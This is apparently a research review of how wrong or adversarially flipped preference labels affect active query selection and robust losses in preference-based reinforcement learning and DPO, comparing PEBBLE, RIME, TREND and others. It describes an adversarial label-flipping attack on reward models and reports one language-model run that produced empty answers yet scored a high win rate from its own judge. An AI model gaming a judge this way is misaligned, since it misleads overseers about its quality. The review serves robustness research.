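Most experiments that combine selected queries with wrong labels come from preference-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent such as a simulated robot learns from comparisons of short clips of its behaviour. When labels are flipped at random, discarding implausible labels helps far more than smoothing them. On several tasks, that advantage shrinks or disappears when the errors fall on near ties, which many selection rules tend to select. No published study appears to vary the selection rule, the loss and an adversary's label flips together at a fixed label budget, so the evidence on how they interact is indirect.

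### The damage from 10% of wrong labels

Much of this work builds on the PEBBLE algorithm. The agent first explores without any reward. PEBBLE then cycles through collecting labels on pairs of clips, fitting a reward model to those labels with the logistic loss, and training the agent on the learned reward. A wrong label can therefore change the reward, then the agent's behaviour, and then the clips available for the next comparison.

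In their B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE often performed poorly when the simulated teacher made mistakes, even at a rate of 10%. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that PEBBLE's average return on Quadruped, a four-legged walking task with 2,000 labels, was 620 with a perfect teacher and 292 with 10% of labels flipped. The drop was much smaller on Walker, a two-legged task with 500 labels, from 877 to 749.

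Lee and colleagues also compared selection rules on Quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels. Rules based on disagreement between predictors or on the entropy of one predictor did best. A coverage rule did no better than random choice, but it chose clips whose raw states were spread out, which is a cruder method than the design rules that use feature differences.

The disagreement and entropy rules selected more near ties than the other rules and still produced better agents. But the teacher in that test could answer that two clips were equally good, and the reward model was then trained towards a probability of one half. Near ties are much safer to query when the labeller doesn't have to choose one clip. On Quadruped, this teacher was even more useful than one that always named the better clip correctly.

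### Smoothing against discarding

Cheng and colleagues compared several remedies at a 30% random flip rate. Every method chose its queries by disagreement sampling with three reward models. The stated budgets were 1,000 labels for Walker, 4,000 for Quadruped, and, for two robot-arm tasks, 20,000 for Button Press and 80,000 for Hammer.

Mean absolute error equals the sigmoid loss up to a constant. The truncated cross-entropy keeps the first four terms of the series for −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded label. Its weight on a label is (1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)⁴], which is 0.47 at a tie and 0.07 at a margin of −4, so this loss is also redescending. Adaptive denoising training drops the labels with the highest loss, gradually raising the share dropped to 30%.

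Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, trains only on labels whose loss is below a moving threshold. It also reverses any label that the model gives a probability below 1 in 1,000. The table shows average return for the walking tasks and percentage success for the arm tasks.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, no remedy | 431 | 125 | 22.0 | 8.6 |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8 | 4.2 |
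| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71.2 | 17.8 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36.0 | 20.2 |
| Adaptive denoising training | 572 | 295 | 74.1 | 37.6 |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0 | 58.5 |

Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 points for RIME on Hammer. The gains on Quadruped may also be overstated, because the baseline of 125 matches the figure that Cheng and colleagues report elsewhere for 2,000 labels, while their figure for 4,000 labels is 165.

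Label smoothing had little chance of helping because its target of 0.95, equivalent to cDPO with ε = 0.05, reduced the push from a flipped label by only a tenth. Lee and colleagues found similarly marginal gains with the same target on Walker, using 500 labels and 10% flips. They describe this as following Christiano and colleagues, but the 2017 method mixed the predicted probability with random answering instead of smoothing the label. At a margin of −4, that mixture gives a label a weight of 0.24, while smoothing gives it 0.93. The failure of smoothing in these tests is therefore little evidence about how well the 2017 method handles mistakes.

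RIME's filter doesn't remove wrong labels on near ties. Its threshold settled at a loss of 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press. Either label on an exact tie has a loss of 0.69, which is below both thresholds, so RIME keeps the label whether it is right or wrong.

The filter also needs a reasonable model to start from. RIME's "warm start" trains the reward model before any labels arrive, using a measure of how unfamiliar each state is. Without it, filtering and reversing labels raised the return on Walker only from 431 to 457, although success on Button Press rose from 22% to 65%. Adding the warm start brought the results to 741 and 80%. Cheng and colleagues say that wrong labels are hard for the filter to identify early on because there is so little data. An active run with a small budget spends much of its time in that early stage.

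Filtering doesn't remove the need for more labels as noise increases. With 500 labels on Walker, RIME's return was 909 at a 10% flip rate and 493 at 30%. Doubling the labels to 1,000 at 30% raised the return to 741. At 40%, increasing the labels from 1,000 to 10,000 raised it only from 498 to 555.

Some methods designed to need fewer labels made noise more harmful. Averaged over five flip rates on Walker, PEBBLE's return was 692, while three such extensions of it scored between 211 and 584. All four methods chose queries by disagreement, so the selection rule doesn't explain the gap. SURF, which scored lowest, uses its reward model to label extra pairs, so one mistake can affect many more comparisons.

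A small test with people gave more encouraging results. Five students with no robotics background each labelled 100 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE. Some of those labels may have reflected honest disagreement about similar clips.

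*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) filters labels with three reward models instead of one. Each model picks the 60% of labels in a batch with the lowest losses and passes them to another model for training. No model trains on its own selection, which helps stop its mistakes from reinforcing themselves. TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations. The queries again came from disagreement sampling, and most other settings came from PEBBLE.

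With 40% of labels flipped at random on Button Press, PEBBLE failed completely. Exchanging labels between models raised success to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. On Hammer at the same flip rate, about 80% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. If the filter keeps 60% of all labels, about 30% of the wrong labels pass and 20% of the correct ones are lost. Demonstrations add information that doesn't depend on the labels, so much of TREND's success isn't evidence about robust losses.

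### Errors that depend on the pair

Random flips suit these filters because many of the flips land on clear-cut pairs. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on errors that depend on what the labeller sees. In different versions, they flipped labels on pairs of similar clips, pairs that differ greatly in some feature such as joint torque, or pairs with the smallest predicted margins. Label budgets ranged from 1,000 on Walker and the running task Cheetah to 80,000 on Hammer. They followed RIME's general set-up and list random, disagreement, entropy and coverage sampling as options, but don't say which they used for the results.

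The table gives average returns with 30% of labels flipped, either at random or on the pairs with the smallest margins.

| Task | RIME, random | RIME, small margins | PEBBLE, random | PEBBLE, small margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 498 | 535 | 280 |
| Cheetah | 473 | 182 | 466 | 322 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 195 | 130 | 146 |
| Sweep Into | 1,718 | 1,618 | 115 | 78 |
| Hammer | 2,391 | 860 | 437 | 878 |
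| Button Press | 2,782 | 865 | 259 | 518 |

On Hammer and Button Press, small-margin errors harmed RIME much more than random errors did, but they harmed PEBBLE less. RIME's large lead under random flips disappeared on Hammer and shrank on Button Press when the errors were small-margin ones. The filter's failure to catch mistakes on near ties would help explain RIME's results.

These results come from five runs each, and some are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. RIME's return on Walker with random flips was 363, about half of what Cheng and colleagues reported for the same number of labels. The small-margin test also produces more wrong labels than ordinary uncertainty would, because it reverses every label in the chosen band. A labeller who can't tell two clips apart should still be right about half the time.

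Li and colleagues emphasise that RIME often failed to beat three algorithms without noise filters. Across their settings, RIME was not the best of the four in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four were equally good, each would fail to come first in 75% of cases, so only the Cheetah result is evidence against RIME.

Li and colleagues also designed an adversarial attack that flips the labels for which the reward model assigns the highest probability to the wrong answer. With 30% of labels flipped, this reduced RIME's return to 85 on Quadruped and 714 on Button Press, well below the results for random flips. But on Walker the return was 550, higher than with random flips. This may be because an accurate model gives wrong answers a substantial probability mostly on near ties, where a mistake has little effect on the agent. Li and colleagues tried this attack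 only on RIME, so we don't know whether an ordinary loss would have done better.

Developers can do better if they know where labeling mistakes are likely. In a test on Walker with errors concentrated on similar clips, Li and colleagues dropped the most similar pairs, in proportion to the known error rate. This consistently beat RIME alone. Like uncertainty weighting, this filtering depends on the pair and not on the recorded label, but it discards the kind of pair that a near-tie rule selects for labeling.

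Errors by AI labellers can follow the same pattern as similar-clip noise and still do limited damage. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small vision-language model, mislabelled 46% of comparisons on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, and most of its mistakes involved similar images. The agent's return was −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random. With a larger model that mislabelled 7%, the random flips did less harm, though Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once.

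*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) tests whether errors on hard examples do extra damage or whether uncertainty sampling just collects more errors. It compares uncertainty and random sampling on three tabular classification datasets, with random noise and with noise that depends on difficulty. With the number of wrong labels matched, it found no reliable evidence that concentrating them on hard examples did more harm, and two comparisons suggested it did less. On average, uncertainty sampling still outperformed random sampling at noise rates up to 30%. The result may not carry over from classification to preferences, but it suggests that errors on near-ties are not always worse than errors elsewhere.

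Another option is to change who labels the hard cases. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* chooses uncertain examples and labellers together. In its classification tests, this method outperformed entropy and random sampling with randomly assigned labellers on every dataset and under every noise model.

### Random selection in language models

Evidence from language models raises the question of whether active selection is worth the extra exposure to label errors. Oh and colleagues compared random selection with a rule that picks high-entropy prompts and then the pairs with the largest predicted margins. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with the plain DPO loss on datasets of 10,000 examples. They gave both selectors the same number of labels from AI judges and did not deliberately flip any.

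On harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection gave higher win rates than active selection for all three models tested: 85.5% against 78.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, 85.1% against 66.4% for Qwen3-1.7B, and 68.5% against 65.1% for Gemma-2B. With Skywork, a strong reward model, the two selection methods were within five points of each other. Active selection took about 20 times as long per cycle (181 seconds against 9).

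The result was different when the labels came from a weak judge, the older reward model DeBERTa. Random selection then reduced average accuracy on general benchmarks by 5 to 12 points, while active selection reduced it by 0.4 to 2 points. This is only a rough test of noisy labels, because a weak judge's errors are systematic. Each average also covers only three runs, and a few collapsed runs account for much of the difference between the two selection methods.

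The win rates can be misleading because the judge that supplied the labels also scored the results. In one Gemma-2B run with a safety-focused judge, the model was giving only empty answers by step 500, yet its win rate exceeded 70%.

For this kind of training, a developer could apparently choose pairs at random with little loss in performance. Because results were equal at equal budgets, selection also gave no reason to collect fewer labels, which is one of the main ways it increases leverage. However, the study doesn't show that each selected label has little influence, because an average over thousands of labels hides the few that contradict the model. Oh and colleagues also tested only one active rule, which doesn't target near ties or poorly covered directions.

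### How the loss changes the next query

Most selection rules use the fitted model, so changing the loss can change which pairs the developer labels next. The D-optimal design in Zhao and Jun's experiments is an exception. It ignores the collected labels, so a wrong label can't affect later queries.

That protection can reduce accuracy. Zhao and Jun trained reward models on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data in batches of 50 queries, using the dataset's own labels with no added flips. Their rule, which combines interval width with closeness to a tie, was consistently more accurate than D-optimal design. Uncertainty sampling lagged behind the combined rule at first but eventually came close. Using the labels to choose queries therefore helped, despite any noise they already contained.

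If smoothing shrinks every margin by the same proportion, a rule that ranks pairs by closeness to a tie still picks the same pairs, but a rule with a fixed threshold may not. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) describes a method that requests a label only when the model is uncertain and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. If such a method queried every pair with a margin between −1.5 and 1.5, it would keep querying almost every pair under cDPO with ε = 0.3, because cDPO pushes margins back down once they pass 0.85.

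Smoothing can also reverse the order of pairs under a rule that combines interval width and margin. Suppose the rule picks the pair with the largest width minus margin. One pair has a width of 1 and a margin of 1, so its score is 0. Another has a width of 0.5 and a margin of 0.2, so its score is 0.3 and the rule picks it. cDPO with ε = 0.3 reduces the margins to about 0.37 and 0.08. If the widths stay the same, the scores become about 0.63 and 0.42, and the rule picks the first pair instead.

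A discounting loss can have a larger effect, because it makes narrow majorities look decisive. In an example with pairs of length 1, β = 1 and a penalty of λ = 1, one direction has 100 labels split 55–45 and another has three labels that agree. Under DPO the fitted margins are 0.19 and 0.88, so a near-tie rule queries the first direction. Under the sigmoid loss they are 1.50 and 0.67, so it queries the second. This could help by adding labels where there are only three, but the rule then does not query the narrow majority, which an adversary could reverse with only six flips.

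These calculations show that the loss can change which queries are selected, but none of the experiments measures how often it does. The closest evidence comes from a variant of RIME that Cheng and colleagues tested on Walker with 1,000 labels and 30% flips. Its filter accepted labels with higher losses on pairs where the reward models disagreed, and the variant did worse than the standard version. They suggest that disagreement jumped with each new batch of queries, so the filter accepted new labels too readily. Disagreement sampling makes this problem likely because it selects the pairs for which such a filter allows the highest losses.

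### What the existing designs can separate

The table shows what each study varied.

| Study | Selection rule | Loss or filter | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six rules | Plain and smoothed, in a separate test | Simulated teachers, including 10% random flips |
| Cheng and colleagues | Disagreement only | Six methods at 30% flips | Mainly random flips |
| Huang and colleagues | Disagreement only | PEBBLE, RIME and TREND | Random flips and AI labellers |
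| Li and colleagues | Not compared | Four algorithms | Random, pair-dependent and adversarial flips |
| Oh and colleagues | Random and one active rule | DPO only | Judges of different quality |
| *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* | Random and uncertainty | Not compared | Random and difficulty-dependent |

Cheng and colleagues can rank remedies for queries chosen by disagreement, but they can't show whether selection made the remedies more or less useful because they had no random-selection group. Oh and colleagues included a random-selection group but tested only one loss. The comparison on 160,000 fixed pairs varied both losses and attacks but didn't select queries. The dueling-bandit simulations attacked learners that chose their own pairs but didn't test the DPO losses.

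A full comparison would give each selection rule the same number of labels, train each loss on the resulting data, and let the adversary plan its flips separately for each combination of rule and loss. Final performance alone wouldn't show the influence of one label, but researchers could measure it with two tests. In the first, they would flip one selected label and retrain on the same pairs. In the second, they would flip the same label and rerun the experiment from that query onwards, using the altered model to select the later queries. The first test would measure the label's direct effect on the fit, and the difference between the two results would measure its effect through later queries.
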